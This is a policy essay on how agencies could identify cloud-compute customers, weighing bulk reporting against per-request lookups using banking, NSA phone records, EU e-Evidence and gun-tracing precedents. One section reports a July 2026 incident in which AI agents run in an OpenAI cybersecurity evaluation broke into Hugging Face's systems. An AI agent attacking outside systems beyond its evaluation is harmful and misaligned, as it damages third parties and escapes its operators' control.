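When TSA moved the matching into one system, it also made airlines collect dates of birth and gender, which they had not had to do before. A 2004 TSA test had already concluded that dates of birth would reduce false matches. The airlines could have used dates of birth without sending anyone's data to the government, so some of the improvement probably came from better records and not from the move.

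Missed matches are equally hard to measure. Before launch, a contractor tested Secure Flight with simulated passengers and a simulated list, and the system missed some of the matches that the contractor had identified. TSA decided that the misses did not pose an unacceptable risk, and that accepting a wider range of birth dates would stop too many innocent people. In September 2014, GAO reported that TSA still lacked timely and reliable information on listed passengers whom the system failed to identify.

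TSA also expanded the programme once it had the data. Under the 2008 rule, TSA would normally compare passengers only with the No Fly and Selectee lists. In April 2011 it finished adding a larger set of watch-list records to its routine checks. By 2014, according to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), the programme was assigning every passenger a risk category. Each change may have had good reasons, but both came within about five years and needed no new data from the airlines.

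The airline case is therefore a decent argument for moving data when every customer needs checking and one weak firm can let a listed person through. It is a weaker argument for cloud investigations, where an agency asks about a few subjects and can usually wait some days for an answer. Applying the Secure Flight arrangement to cloud providers would also mean reporting every new customer to the government. Cryptography can keep the list secret without that reporting.

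### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. An agency could use it to learn which of its subjects are customers of a provider without revealing any of the names to the provider.

If the agency hashed the names before sending them, that would not be enough to hide them from the provider. A hash function is a public formula that turns any text into a code of fixed length, so the provider could hash its own customers' names and see which codes matched. It could then identify most of the others by hashing the names in a published register of companies.

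The usual remedy is for each side to add a secret number. Suppose the agency's list contains Desert Heron and a second company, Blue Mesa. The provider's customers are Desert Heron, a bakery and a university. With unrealistically small numbers, the exchange goes like this:

1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn names into numbers. Desert Heron becomes 4, Blue Mesa 9, the bakery 6 and the university 13.
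2. The agency picks a secret number, 3. It raises each of its numbers to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. So 4 becomes 18 and 9 becomes 16, and it sends 18 and 16 to the provider.
3. The provider picks its own secret, 5, and does the same to the numbers it received. It returns 3 and 6, in the same order. It also does this to its three customers, which gives 12, 2 and 4, and sends those in a random order.
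4. The agency applies its secret to the customers' numbers and gets 3, 8 and 18. Its own list now reads 3 and 6. The number 3 is in both, and it came from Desert Heron.

This works because the order of the two secrets doesn't matter. Raising 4 to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same remainder as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3. The provider saw only 18 and 16, so it knows that the agency asked about two subjects, but not who they were or whether either matched. The agency knows that the provider has three customers and that one of them is Desert Heron. With a number as small as 23, either side could quickly try every possible secret, so real systems use numbers too large for today's computers to do this.

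The method is fast enough for routine use. *Fast Private Set Intersection from Homomorphic Encryption* (Chen, Laine and Rindal, 2017) tested a related method on a case much like a lookup, where one side has a short list and the other a long one. Comparing 5,000 entries with 16 million took 36 seconds, after 71 seconds of preparation, and the two sides exchanged only 12.5 megabytes. Kolesnikov, Kumaresan, Rosulek and colleagues (2016) compared two lists of about a million entries each in 3.8 seconds.

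The 2017 test used 32-bit entries, which have only about 4.3 billion possible values. If the parties had converted company names to codes that short, a comparison of that size would have produced about 19 matches by chance. A real lookup would need longer codes and somewhat more time, but the extra time would hardly matter because banks have two weeks to reply.

Spelling is a much bigger obstacle than speed. The formula gives "Dessert Heron" and "Desert Heron" unrelated numbers, so the comparison misses the match. The agency can add likely misspellings to its list, but it can't guess a label such as "dht-prod". The provider's staff can't check for namesakes either, because they don't know who matched. If 150 customers share a subject's name, the agency learns only that the name appears in the provider's records. The method therefore suits email addresses, cryptocurrency wallets and registration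 numbers better than names.

Private set intersection also does not stop an agency from submitting names it has no good reason to look up. Under the bank system, thousands of compliance staff can see whom agencies are asking about. With private set intersection, an official could submit a politician, or every company in Dubai, and the provider would see only the number of entries. Some versions accept only entries signed by a third party, which helps if the signer is independent of the agency. A dishonest provider could also leave a valuable customer out of its own list.

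A match still discloses customer information, so the same legal limits apply to the reply. When the agency follows up, it also has to tell the two providers with a match which company it is asking about. The other 48 providers never learn the company's identity, which removes most of the risk of leaks and of account closures by providers that don't serve the company.

### Safeguards

Since the subject of a lookup rarely learns of it, someone else has to check that the request was proper. Under 314(a), the agency certifies its own suspicion, and FinCEN's review has rejected few requests. A cloud version could require a named senior official to sign for each subject and state the evidence, and an office outside the requesting agency to approve the request. In a 2025 comment to FinCEN on 314(a), one person asked for a warrant requirement. That would protect people best, but a judge issues a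 warrant only on probable cause, and investigators often use a lookup to find the evidence for it.

Logs allow later checking, but they can add to the privacy problem. One organisation asked FinCEN to clarify how banks should document searches that find nothing. Another wanted limits on how long firms keep request data, along with stronger encryption and audits. If a provider kept every list as proof of its searches, it would build up an archive of people the government had suspected. It could instead delete the names and record only the request number, the time, the number of accounts searched and a hash of the whole file. An auditor could then compare the hash with the clearing office's copy.

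The clearing office should keep the fuller log, including who asked, on what evidence and what happened afterwards. Someone outside the department should read it, because agencies tend to judge themselves kindly. Congress set ten conditions for TSA's Secure Flight programme, including ones on redress, false matches, privacy and protection from hackers. The Department of Homeland Security certified in September 2008 that it had met all ten, but GAO reported in January 2009 that TSA had generally not met five of them. TSA then did more work, and by April GAO judged that it had generally met nine and had a plan to finish the tenth. Congress had required GAO to keep reviewing the programme until TSA met every condition, which gave TSA a reason to fix the problems quickly.

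Auditors could also test the providers by opening a few accounts under invented names, adding those names to a list and checking which providers report them. This would measure the missed matches that FinCEN can't count. If a provider closed one of the invented accounts soon after receiving the list, the auditors would learn that it was using the list for more than answering the request.

Deletion rules have to cover the government's copies too. Most apparent matches in a search by name are likely to be other people with the same name, and an agency has no further use for their details once it has ruled them out. A rule that bound only the clearing office would not cover copies held elsewhere, such as the cash reports the FBI has downloaded. A cloud rule would therefore need to set one deletion date for every agency that received an answer and have the auditors check that the agencies met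 it.

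## Finding threats nobody has named yet

The main weakness of a named lookup is that an agency can only ask about names it already has, and no clearing office or auditor can fix this. If nobody in government has heard of Desert Heron, it won't be on any list, and the two providers that rent chips to it will never search for it.

A lookup can still find some people the agency has never heard of, because the agency's list can include an identifier, such as a network address, without a name. If someone attacks a hospital from a rented server, the hospital's logs show the server's network address and the time of the attack. The provider that owns the address can then find the account and give the agency the account holder's name. A lookup fails when the agency has no identifier to send.

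People use "unknown threat" for at least three situations, and what would help differs between them.

| What is unknown | Example | What the agency could put on a list |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A programmer with no record rents a few dozen GPUs to train a model that writes malicious software | Nothing |
| The name a known person is using | Desert Heron's owner rents chips through a new company in his cousin's name | The owner's name, which the provider may not have |
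| The total across providers | A company spreads a great deal of compute over ten operators, and each sees a modest customer | Nothing, although the agency could describe the behaviour exactly |

When known people use new names, the difficulty is largely in matching identities and tracing ownership, so providers could reduce it by keeping better records. The other two problems are harder, and supporters of bulk reporting usually cite them. They argue that if the government held everyone's records, it could find people it did not know to ask about.

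The United States has tried both approaches with telephone records. For about fourteen years the government held the records itself, and then it left them with the phone companies and sent requests. Comparing the two periods is the closest available test of whether finding unknown threats depends on who holds the data.

### Searching outward from a known number

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications for US intelligence, began gathering Americans' phone records in bulk soon after the attacks of September 2001. From 2006 it relied on section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which also set up the bank lookups. A special court renewed the order for these records about every ninety days. The programme aimed to identify communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects, according to an official overview reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection*, on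 the legal blog barnoldlaw (2014).

Each record contained the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but nothing that anyone said. The companies sent new records every day, and the NSA kept them for five years.

Even with all this data, an analyst could not search for people who behaved like terrorists. The court's orders required the analyst to start from a number, called a seed, and to have a reasonable suspicion, based on facts the analyst could state, that the number was connected with a particular terrorist group. In 2012 the NSA used about 300 seeds.

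The search went outward from the seed in steps, or hops. The first hop returned every number in contact with the seed during the five years. The second returned every number in contact with those, and the third went one step further. If each phone has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, the first hop returns 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third 421,875. In January 2014 President Obama limited searches to two hops, which would cut the result by a factor of 75 in this example.

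So even a search of the bulk database had to start from a known suspect. It could find an unknown person who had been in touch with the suspect, or with someone who had. The database also held records of people with no such connection, but no permitted search would have picked them out.

An agency could search cloud records the same way, using details that accounts share instead of phone calls. Suppose a provider confirms that Desert Heron is a customer, and a subpoena shows which bank card pays the bill. The agency sends the card number to all fifty providers, and one finds that the card also pays for an account in the name of Blue Mesa, a company the agency had never heard of. Blue Mesa's login addresses may lead to a third account. An analyst with a central database could do this in a minute. Lookups might take weeks because each hop needs a new request, but the agency would find the same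 accounts as long as the providers have kept the records.

### What the programme had found by 2014

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, and its members could read the classified files. In January 2014 it concluded that the phone programme had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes the finding as unanimous. EPIC is a privacy group that had long campaigned against the programme.

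Common Dreams (2014) quotes the Board as finding "no instance" in which the programme directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack. In seven years, the programme arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the Board saw reason to believe that the FBI might have found him without the NSA.

That man was a San Diego taxi driver. In 2013 a jury convicted him of sending $8,500 to al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group. The NSA had noticed that his phone was in indirect contact with a Somali number it already associated with the group. Searching outward from a known number can therefore find an unknown person, but a request to the phone companies about that number could probably have found him too.

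According to the Board, the programme helped mainly in two other ways. It gave investigators more leads about the contacts of people they already suspected, and it showed that some foreign plots had no connection with anyone in the United States. The second benefit would matter to an agency that has just learned of a weapons laboratory abroad and wants to confirm that no American provider serves it. Finding nothing in a search of every record is stronger evidence of that than hearing nothing from fifty providers that may not have looked.

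The President's own review group had similarly concluded a month earlier that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks" and should end, as the Cato Institute notes.

Three of the Board's five members recommended ending the programme. Free Government Information, a librarians' site, lists dissents by the other two, Elisebeth Collins Cook and Rachel Brand. Brand argued that a programme meant to prevent rare attacks should be judged with a longer view, not simply by whether it has already stopped one.

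She had a point about the statistics. Suppose the programme had a 50% chance of catching any hidden plot with an American link. If there were two such plots in the seven years, it had a 25% chance of missing both, so finding none would be weak evidence that it didn't work. If there were five, the chance of missing them all falls to about 3%. Nobody knows how many there were. But the programme also identified almost no unknown suspects, and there were surely more of those than plots, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for how little it found.

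The result carries over to cloud customers only in part. A phone record shows who called whom, but nothing in a single call marks the caller as dangerous. Billing records for compute show how much computing power a customer rents, which is part of what worries the government. An official could sort them by size and find the largest renters without starting from a known suspect. The phone programme is therefore good evidence that tracing chains of contacts will reveal little, but weaker evidence against a register of large customers.

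### Leaving the records with the companies

The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the bulk programme. From the end of that November, the records stayed with the companies and the NSA had to request them. Except in an emergency, it needed a judge's approval for each seed. It sent the approved number to the companies, received the numbers in contact with it, and sent those back to get the second hop, which was the limit. An order could last up to 180 days, with new records arriving daily.

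The new programme worked much like a series of named lookups, with a judge doing what FinCEN does for the banks. The Act did not require companies to keep records longer than they otherwise would. The returned records contained no names or addresses, so the NSA had to find those elsewhere.

Many people expected the change to shrink the amount of data that reached the government, and compared with collecting nearly everybody's calls it did. The volumes were still enormous. PCLOB reported in 2020 that the NSA had received these records:

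| Year | Call records received |
|---|---|
| 2016 | more than 151 million |
| 2017 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 434 million |

In 2018 the records involved more than 19 million different phone numbers. FCW, a trade publication on federal technology, reported that the NSA had targeted 11 people that year, which works out to about 39 million records and 1.7 million phone numbers per target.

Some of the records were duplicates, and some concerned numbers that businesses use for marketing. The marketing numbers probably account for many of the records, because if a telemarketer once called a suspect, everyone else the telemarketer called is two hops from the suspect.

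Cloud records have the same problem. Thousands of unconnected people may log in through one university network or commercial privacy service, and a search that follows links through its address would bring in all of them. A cloud rule could stop a search at any identifier that more than, say, twenty accounts share. The search would miss an occasional real connection, but an agency could do little with a list of several thousand unconnected people.

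The errors were a bigger problem than the volume of records. In 2018 the NSA announced that the companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive, and it deleted everything it had collected under the new law since 2015. PCLOB found several problems with the accuracy of the data and with compliance. The NSA put considerable effort into fixing the errors, but they came back.

The two-step search made such mistakes spread. If a company's first reply included a wrong number, the NSA sent that number back as a new query, and the second reply contained a stranger's calls. The Board pointed to the complexity of using business records for intelligence. Phone companies keep call records to run their networks and bill customers, and an entry can be good enough for billing but still mislead someone who treats it as proof of who called whom.

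Cloud billing records are hard for customers to fake, but they could mislead in a similar way. A reseller's account may combine the usage of forty customers, or a company may hand an account over to a buyer halfway through the month. An agency that searches outward from such an account would treat several people's activity as one person's. It would be safer to check each link against a second record before sending the next request.

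The programme cost more than $100 million over three years. It led to 15 intelligence reports, and the FBI told PCLOB that most of them repeated what it already knew. Only two gave the bureau unique information. After one, the FBI checked a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number that US authorities already knew about, and it led to a new foreign-intelligence investigation. That is nearly $7 million a report, or more than $50 million for each of the two with unique information.

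The NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019, and its legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

Other things changed between the two periods besides who held the records. Members of the Board attributed some of the low yield to changes in technology since the first version of the programme, as people had moved from phone calls to messaging apps, which leave no record with a phone company. Searches in the later period also went two hops, instead of the three allowed for most of the earlier period. Still, the bulk database had found almost no unknown suspects while the government held it, so leaving the records with the companies could not have reduced discovery by much. Both versions depended on a seed, which probably limited them more than where the data was held.

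### Questions about the past

Bulk storage has one clear technical advantage, and the best account of it comes from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. After the 2013 NSA leaks, President Obama asked whether software could let intelligence agencies collect information about particular targets instead of collecting in bulk. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), written by an expert committee, concluded that no software can fully replace bulk collection.

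When an agency learns of a new suspect, it can start collecting his communications from that day, but it can see what he did earlier only if somebody stored the records while he was still unknown. Better software can choose targets more quickly and accurately, but it can't recover records that nobody kept.

According to Associated Press' *Science panel* (2015), the committee concluded that ending all bulk collection "would have costs in intelligence capabilities", but acknowledged that the practice makes many people uncomfortable. Its brief was technical, so it did not judge whether the intelligence was worth the loss of privacy. The committee's finding is therefore compatible with PCLOB's. Stored records can answer questions that nothing else can, but in seven years the answers had hardly ever led to an unknown terrorist.

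The committee counted collection as bulk if a significant portion of the data concerned people who were not current targets, however the agency had obtained it. By that test the 2018 phone records look like bulk collection too, since they covered 19 million numbers for 11 targets. But PCLOB states that the later programme did not collect in bulk, because every search began with an approved number. The same argument could arise over a cloud lookup that began with a single name but hopped freely from account to account.

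Cloud providers could answer most questions about the past as well as a government database could, if they kept their records for as long. Phone companies were not required to do so. Federal rules required them to keep long-distance billing records for 18 months, while the NSA kept its copies for five years, so the government might have the only record of a three-year-old call.

Provider retention falls short in three other cases. A small company that rents out GPUs may go bankrupt and lose its customer files along with its servers. A provider may keep billing records but delete the login addresses, which an investigator needs to search outward. And a provider that has knowingly served a weapons laboratory has a strong motive to destroy its records. A regulator could deal with the first two cases by setting retention periods for each type of record and making a failing provider hand its files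 to a custodian. The third requires someone outside the provider to hold a copy of the records, or at least a fingerprint of them, so that an auditor can tell if they have been changed.

Heim and colleagues, whose paper makes record keeping one of cloud providers' main roles, expected these records to help with attribution after an incident, meaning finding out who was responsible. Suppose a harmful model appears online in 2029 and experts estimate how much compute its training took and roughly when. An agency doesn't know the developer's name, but each provider could search its own billing records for customers who rented that much compute in that period. Such a pattern query describes behaviour instead of naming a person. It needs no central database if the customer did all the work with one provider.

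The committee was more hopeful about controlling data after collection. It recommended automated systems that keep the data separate, restrict the searches staff can run and record every use for auditors. All three controls would work for lookup requests as well as for a bulk database.

### How many flags would be right

A government with everybody's records could also search without a seed, using software to pick out customers who resemble known threats. This looks like the most direct way to find an unknown person. The main difficulty is that dangerous customers are very rare, so most of the people the software picks out would probably be harmless.

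Suppose 50 of one million cloud customers are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be very good for software that infers intentions from billing and login records. It flags 45 dangerous customers and about 10,000 people and companies that have done nothing wrong, so roughly 1 in 223 flags is correct.

A flagged customer is still about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, whose chance is one in 20,000. That may justify a second look at the provider's own files, but it is nowhere near enough for a subpoena, let alone for closing an account. If a proper check took two hours per customer, checking everyone flagged would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people.

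The table changes one thing at a time.

| Search | Dangerous customers flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 45 | 10,000 | 0.45% |
| Catches all 50, wrongly flags 1% | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| First search, then a second independent test of the same quality | 40 | 100 | 29% |
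| First detector, used only on 2,000 large chip renters, 20 of them dangerous | 18 | 20 | 48% |

Catching every dangerous customer hardly improves the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all the flags fall on innocent customers. Reducing false flags helps much more. For half the flags to be correct across the full million customers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent customer in 22,000.

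The calculation for the second test in the table assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but in practice they would often make the same ones. Both a payment test and a usage test could flag a start-up that pays through its parent company and suddenly rents 500 GPUs, and for the same harmless reasons. The share of flags that are correct would then be well under 29%.

The search in the last row works best because dangerous customers are more common in the group it starts with. It would need only a list of large renters, which a threshold report provides. However, it misses the other 30 dangerous customers, who use ordinary servers. The figure of 20 dangerous customers among the large renters is also invented, like the other figures. If only two of those renters were dangerous, the detector would flag about two dangerous renters and 20 harmless ones.

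A real agency would also struggle to learn how good its detector was, because there are few confirmed examples of dangerous cloud customers to test it on. If a detector caught 18 of 20 known cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The known cases are also likely to be the careless ones, because investigators managed to find them. Heim and colleagues list making the classification of computing jobs robust to evasion as an unsolved problem.

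A provider running the same detector on its own customers would face the same odds, so this isn't a problem specific to central storage. A central database might do a little better, because it could compare a customer's accounts at several providers before flagging the customer. But the cases it was looking for would still be just as rare. A named lookup avoids the problem by starting with people an agency already has evidence against, which also means it can't find the programmer with no record.

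### Use that no single provider can see

The best argument for pooling data is that some customers would look harmless even to a perfect detector at any one provider. For example, a company could split its rentals between unconnected providers to stay under a threshold at each. Each provider's records would be accurate and complete, but nobody would have all the numbers needed to calculate the company's total rentals, which is the figure that matters.

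A company that rented just under the export rule's 12 million TPP from each of ten such operators would have almost 120 million in total. Named lookups would reveal this only if the agency already suspected the company and asked for amounts as well as a yes or no. A pattern query for customers above the threshold would also miss the company, because each operator would correctly answer that it had none.

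This problem differs from the one that defeated the phone programme. An official with pooled records can add up the amounts for each customer without a seed or a guess about anyone's intentions. Poor records will make some totals wrong, but there is no innocent majority producing false flags. Most customers with large totals will be lawful, and the official can set many of them aside by checking where their ultimate parents have their headquarters.

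A customer's total rentals across operators would mean little in law unless the rule changed. As the rule stands, rentals from ten unconnected operators appear to be ten separate amounts, each allowed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has rescinded, instead let each customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to the National Law Review. A limit like that works only if somebody adds up what different suppliers deliver.

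BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, but the present wording leaves some doubt about which ones count as linked. The National Law Review notes that digital links count as well as physical ones. If a customer connected its rented chips at several operators to train one model, a regulator might argue that the sites had become linked. But Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that are networked to work as a whole, and it isn't obvious that a customer's own software would do that to sites whose operators have no dealings with each other and might not know about the connection.

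Splitting one very large training run over ten operators would also make it much less efficient, because the chips exchange results constantly and connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one building. A customer loses much less by splitting up many small experiments, the production of training data or the serving of a finished model to users, because those jobs divide easily. Pooling would therefore help more with enforcing a cap on a company's total compute than with finding a single record-breaking training run.

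Banks' cash reports have the same gap. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of five banks in one day triggers no report, so the government's database has no deposits to add up. A pool of cloud records would therefore need a reporting threshold well below the level that concerns the government.

If providers reported every rental above 1 million TPP, about 63 H100s, a customer would need more than a dozen operators to reach 12 million without appearing in the pool. That floor would leave out nearly all customers, since only one account in a thousand at the invented provider with two million accounts had ever rented 64 or more AI chips. For the customers it included, the pool would need only their identity, ultimate owner, and the amount and dates of their rentals to add up each customer's total across providers.

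The sum still depends on recognising when several customers have the same owner. BIS expected companies to try to avoid the new rule by splitting up, and the National Law Review quotes the preamble's concern about "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Katten advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each customer group across linked sites, so that subsidiaries count together. Each operator can do this for its own customers, but to do it for the whole market, someone would need to know that, for example, companies in Singapore, Dubai and Luxembourg have the same owner, and would need all three to have told the truth.

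A determined customer can therefore defeat a pool by using a different front company with each operator. This takes more effort than splitting alone, because each front company must get past a sales team, pass a credit check and give a plausible reason for wanting hundreds of GPUs. Payments may expose the group, since the money for ten front companies often comes from one place. An agency could then add that payer's account number to a list it sends to every operator.

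## How long each approach takes and how much work it makes

An agency that sends a payer's account number to every operator can wait about four weeks for answers under the bank procedure. Searching a database the government already holds takes seconds, but each report reaches the database only some time after the event.

### The two timelines in banking

Suppose FinCEN approves the Houston agent's request on 1 June, the day after it posted a list. The freight owner's name goes out with the next list on 14 June, though an average request waits only a week. Firms have until 28 June to reply. FinCEN emails matches to the agency every night, so the agent might learn of the match at the credit union in Laredo on 15 June, or not until the end of the month. She then needs a subpoena. If she gets one in three days and the credit union answers it in three weeks, she has the account statements between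 9 and 22 July.

Bulk reports have fixed deadlines. A firm must file a cash report within 15 days of the transaction. It must file a suspicion report within 30 days of first detecting the suspicious activity, or within 60 days if it has not yet identified a suspect. If the suspicious activity is urgent, it must also phone law enforcement immediately.

Nobody has to read a cash report once it is in the database, and investigators never open most of them.

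The better system depends on how old the information is. The agent can get records of last year's deposits from the database right away. But if the freight owner opened an account last week with a $2,000 transfer, the database probably has no record of it, while a lookup would find the account.

FinCEN also runs a faster channel for stolen money, the Rapid Response Program, in which it contacts its foreign counterparts so that they can freeze a payment before the thief moves it on. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN counted 392 referrals covering more than $362.6 million, and its counterparts froze half of that money. The program can work quickly because the victim knows which account received the money, so nobody has to ask thousands of banks who the customer is.

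### A training run against the clock

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 26 days on 48,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Suppose Blue Mesa, the other invented company, starts one on 2 March 2027 and finishes on 28 March. The table shows when an agency would learn that Blue Mesa was renting the chips. The lookup entries are for an agency that already has the company's name on 2 March and sends it out that day.

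| Route | Latest date the agency learns of the rental | Days of training left |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly threshold report, due on the first business day of the next month | 1 April | None |
| Report within 15 days, as in Commerce's 2024 proposal | 17 March | 11 |
| Lookup on the bank timetable | 30 March | None |
| Lookup sent at once, ten days to answer | 12 March | 16 |
| Lookup sent at once, eight hours to answer | 2 March | 26 |

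A monthly report and a lookup on the bank timetable could both arrive after the model is finished, when the agency could still investigate but couldn't stop the training. The 15-day report is more likely to arrive in time, although under the 2024 proposal the 15 days would have started only when the provider knew about the training run.

A customer that wants 48,000 chips also has to negotiate for them, probably for months. A report due when the customer signs the contract would come before any of these dates. There is no such warning when a customer rents 500 chips by the hour, so the deadline matters more.

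### The EU's orders for electronic evidence

The European Union has a much faster system for requests to cloud providers. Since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state has been able to send a binding order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. Judge-Raza (2026) explains in *EU e-Evidence* that the rules cover many cloud-hosting services and apply wherever the provider stores the data. They also cover a company with no office in the EU if it has a significant number of users there or aims its services at a member state. They do not cover financial services.

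A provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, which means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. Under the older procedure, in which one country's authorities asked another's to collect the evidence, the limit was 120 days, according to *Нови европейски правила регламентират как ще се събират дигитални доказателства*, a report by the Bulgarian public broadcaster BNT.

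The regulation, whose text is in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, has different rules for different kinds of data. An authority that wants the content of messages, or most traffic data, must usually notify the provider's host country, which has ten days to object. The provider waits for that check except in an emergency, when it sends the data within eight hours. In that case, the host country can still object within 96 hours and require the authority to delete the data. An authority doesn't have to give this notice for data it wants only to identify a user, so the provider can send that data as soon as it finds the record.

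If an order has missing or mistaken details, the provider can ask the authority for clarification. The authority has five days to respond, and the provider's deadline is paused in the meantime. US banks have no equivalent process when a 314(a) request gives them only a common name and an old address.

The EU also has a separate preservation order, which makes a provider keep data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, while the authority prepares its request. This would help in cloud investigations, because a provider may delete login addresses or network measurements long before its billing records. Judge-Raza notes that preserving data generally avoids conflict with the US Stored Communications Act, because the provider discloses nothing. An agency could therefore have Blue Mesa's records preserved on the first day and settle later whether it was entitled to see them.

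These orders are a closer substitute for a subpoena than for a search across providers, because each goes to one provider that the authority already believes has the data. An authority that didn't know which of fifty providers served Blue Mesa would need fifty orders, and it would have to justify each as necessary and proportionate while expecting about two to produce anything. But the ten-day deadline shows how quickly legislators think a provider can find an account, check the order and send the records.

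It is too early to say how often providers meet the deadline, because the orders have applied for only about three months and there seem to be no published response times. Some countries can't use the orders yet. In September, Loupia (2026) reported in *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* that French magistrates still could not use them because France had not passed the necessary law. According to BNT, Bulgaria had not decided which of its authorities could issue the orders, and the European Commission had opened infringement proceedings against it.

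*A Prosecutor in Another Country Wants Your Data in 8 Hours* (Handsche, 2026), a talk for network operators, describes a decentralised IT system for exchanging orders that has a hard limit on the size of what it carries and might not be fully rolled out when orders start to arrive. Handsche calls the deadlines "an on-call problem rather than a policy memo". Operators also lose time, or the evidence itself, through older habits such as overwriting logs or sending a screenshot in place of a record.

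EU member states must set maximum fines of at least 2% of worldwide annual turnover for providers that ignore an enforceable order. A bank's reply to a 314(a) request is simpler than a provider's reply to an EU order, and banks get longer to send it.

### Tracing guns through dealers' records

Firearm tracing is an older American case in which private businesses keep the records and the government asks for them one at a time. When police recover a gun, they send its details to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF uses the serial number to ask the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun, then asks the wholesaler which shop bought it, and then asks the shop for the customer's name. Congress has barred ATF from creating a central register of gun owners.

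Federal law gives each business 24 hours to answer an ATF trace request. ATF usually completes an urgent trace in about a day, but a routine one tends to take a week or two, because it may involve three or four businesses and some of them search paper files. A similar chain would slow a cloud lookup that ran through resellers. If the provider, the reseller and the reseller's customer each took ten days, the agency would wait a month to learn who was using the chips.

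ATF failed to identify a buyer for a little under a quarter of the guns it tried to trace from 2017 to 2021, according to its figures. Some guns had no legible serial number, some were too old for the records to exist, and some police forces sent the wrong description. Even a successful trace identifies only the first retail buyer, who may have sold the gun years before the crime. A cloud provider's files have much the same limits, since an account holder may be a front company or may have given the login to someone else.

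Firearm tracing shows that asking each business in turn can be quick without a central register, provided the request contains an exact identifier. A shop can check a serial number against its records without having to work out which of several people with the same name the police mean. ATF also takes over the records of dealers that go out of business, although its staff may have to search them page by page, which slows those traces. A similar archive would still be useful for GPU rental companies that go bankrupt.

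### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, seven days after the attack ended and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts.

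Hugging Face's logs would normally have held the attackers' network addresses. Public registers show who owns each address, so investigators could have sent the owner a request without contacting the other providers. If the agents connected directly from machines that OpenAI rented, one request would probably have led to OpenAI. If they went through other people's computers, investigators would have needed another request for each computer along the way.

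How much time a request could have saved depends almost entirely on the deadline. On the bank timetable, a request made on 16 July might not have gone out until 30 July, with answers due by 13 August, long after OpenAI had found the cause itself. A ten-day deadline would have ended on 26 July, also too late. With an eight-hour deadline, the answer could have come on 16 or 17 July, three or four days sooner, or perhaps a week sooner if Hugging Face had gone to the authorities as soon as the attack ended. But the EU requires a threat to life or critical infrastructure for the eight-hour deadline, and a prosecutor might have struggled to describe an intrusion at Hugging Face that way.

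A faster lookup would have let OpenAI contain the agents earlier, but it would not have shortened the attack, which was over before Hugging Face disclosed it.

A provider can also forward an abuse complaint to its customer within hours, without involving a government agency or telling anyone who the customer is. This route was available in OpenAI's case. OpenAI was not hiding from its provider, and it had every reason to check its own logs once it knew the traffic came from its machines. A lookup is more useful when the customer is the attacker, because a forwarded complaint would only warn them.

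Routine reports would have helped very little in this case. Threshold reports would have listed OpenAI every month as one of the world's largest users of compute, but nothing in them would have linked it to the break-in. An agency would have needed login or network records to make that link, and no government proposes to collect those in bulk from every provider.

### What the bank lookups cost

*Agency Information Collection Activities* (FinCEN, 2025) estimates that 314(a) requests take firms 555,702 hours and cost them about $67.5 million a year. That estimate covers only state, local and foreign requests and FinCEN's own, which averaged 116 a year, because the law on government paperwork exempts requests that FinCEN sends for federal investigators. Federal investigators made 782 requests in 2024. In its footnotes, FinCEN estimates that those requests took 5.2 million hours and cost $637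 million, or about 408 hours for each institution.

By the same method, if each of 13,887 institutions searched for all 6,883 subjects in fiscal 2025, the whole programme involved about 95.6 million searches. At FinCEN's average of four minutes each, those searches would have taken 6.4 million hours, or 459 hours per institution. At the $120 an hour that FinCEN uses, they would have cost roughly $765 million.

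FinCEN's estimate of four minutes per subject is based on software doing most of the searching, so the use of software is no reason to treat 6.4 million hours as an upper limit. FinCEN allows two to five minutes for a subject when the result is clear, and between 15 minutes and two and a quarter hours when staff have to investigate an apparent match. Clear results are much more common, so the average search comes to three and a half minutes. FinCEN adds half a minute for reporting the result, although a firm that finds nothing does not reply.

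In 2022 FinCEN first proposed an estimate of four minutes per subject, then raised it to 32 after firms complained. FinCEN's *Supporting Statement* (2025) returned to four minutes, on the grounds that most firms use established and often automated processes, and that most searches produce either no match or an obvious one. The return to four minutes accounts for most of the fall in the official burden from 2.9 million hours to 555,702.

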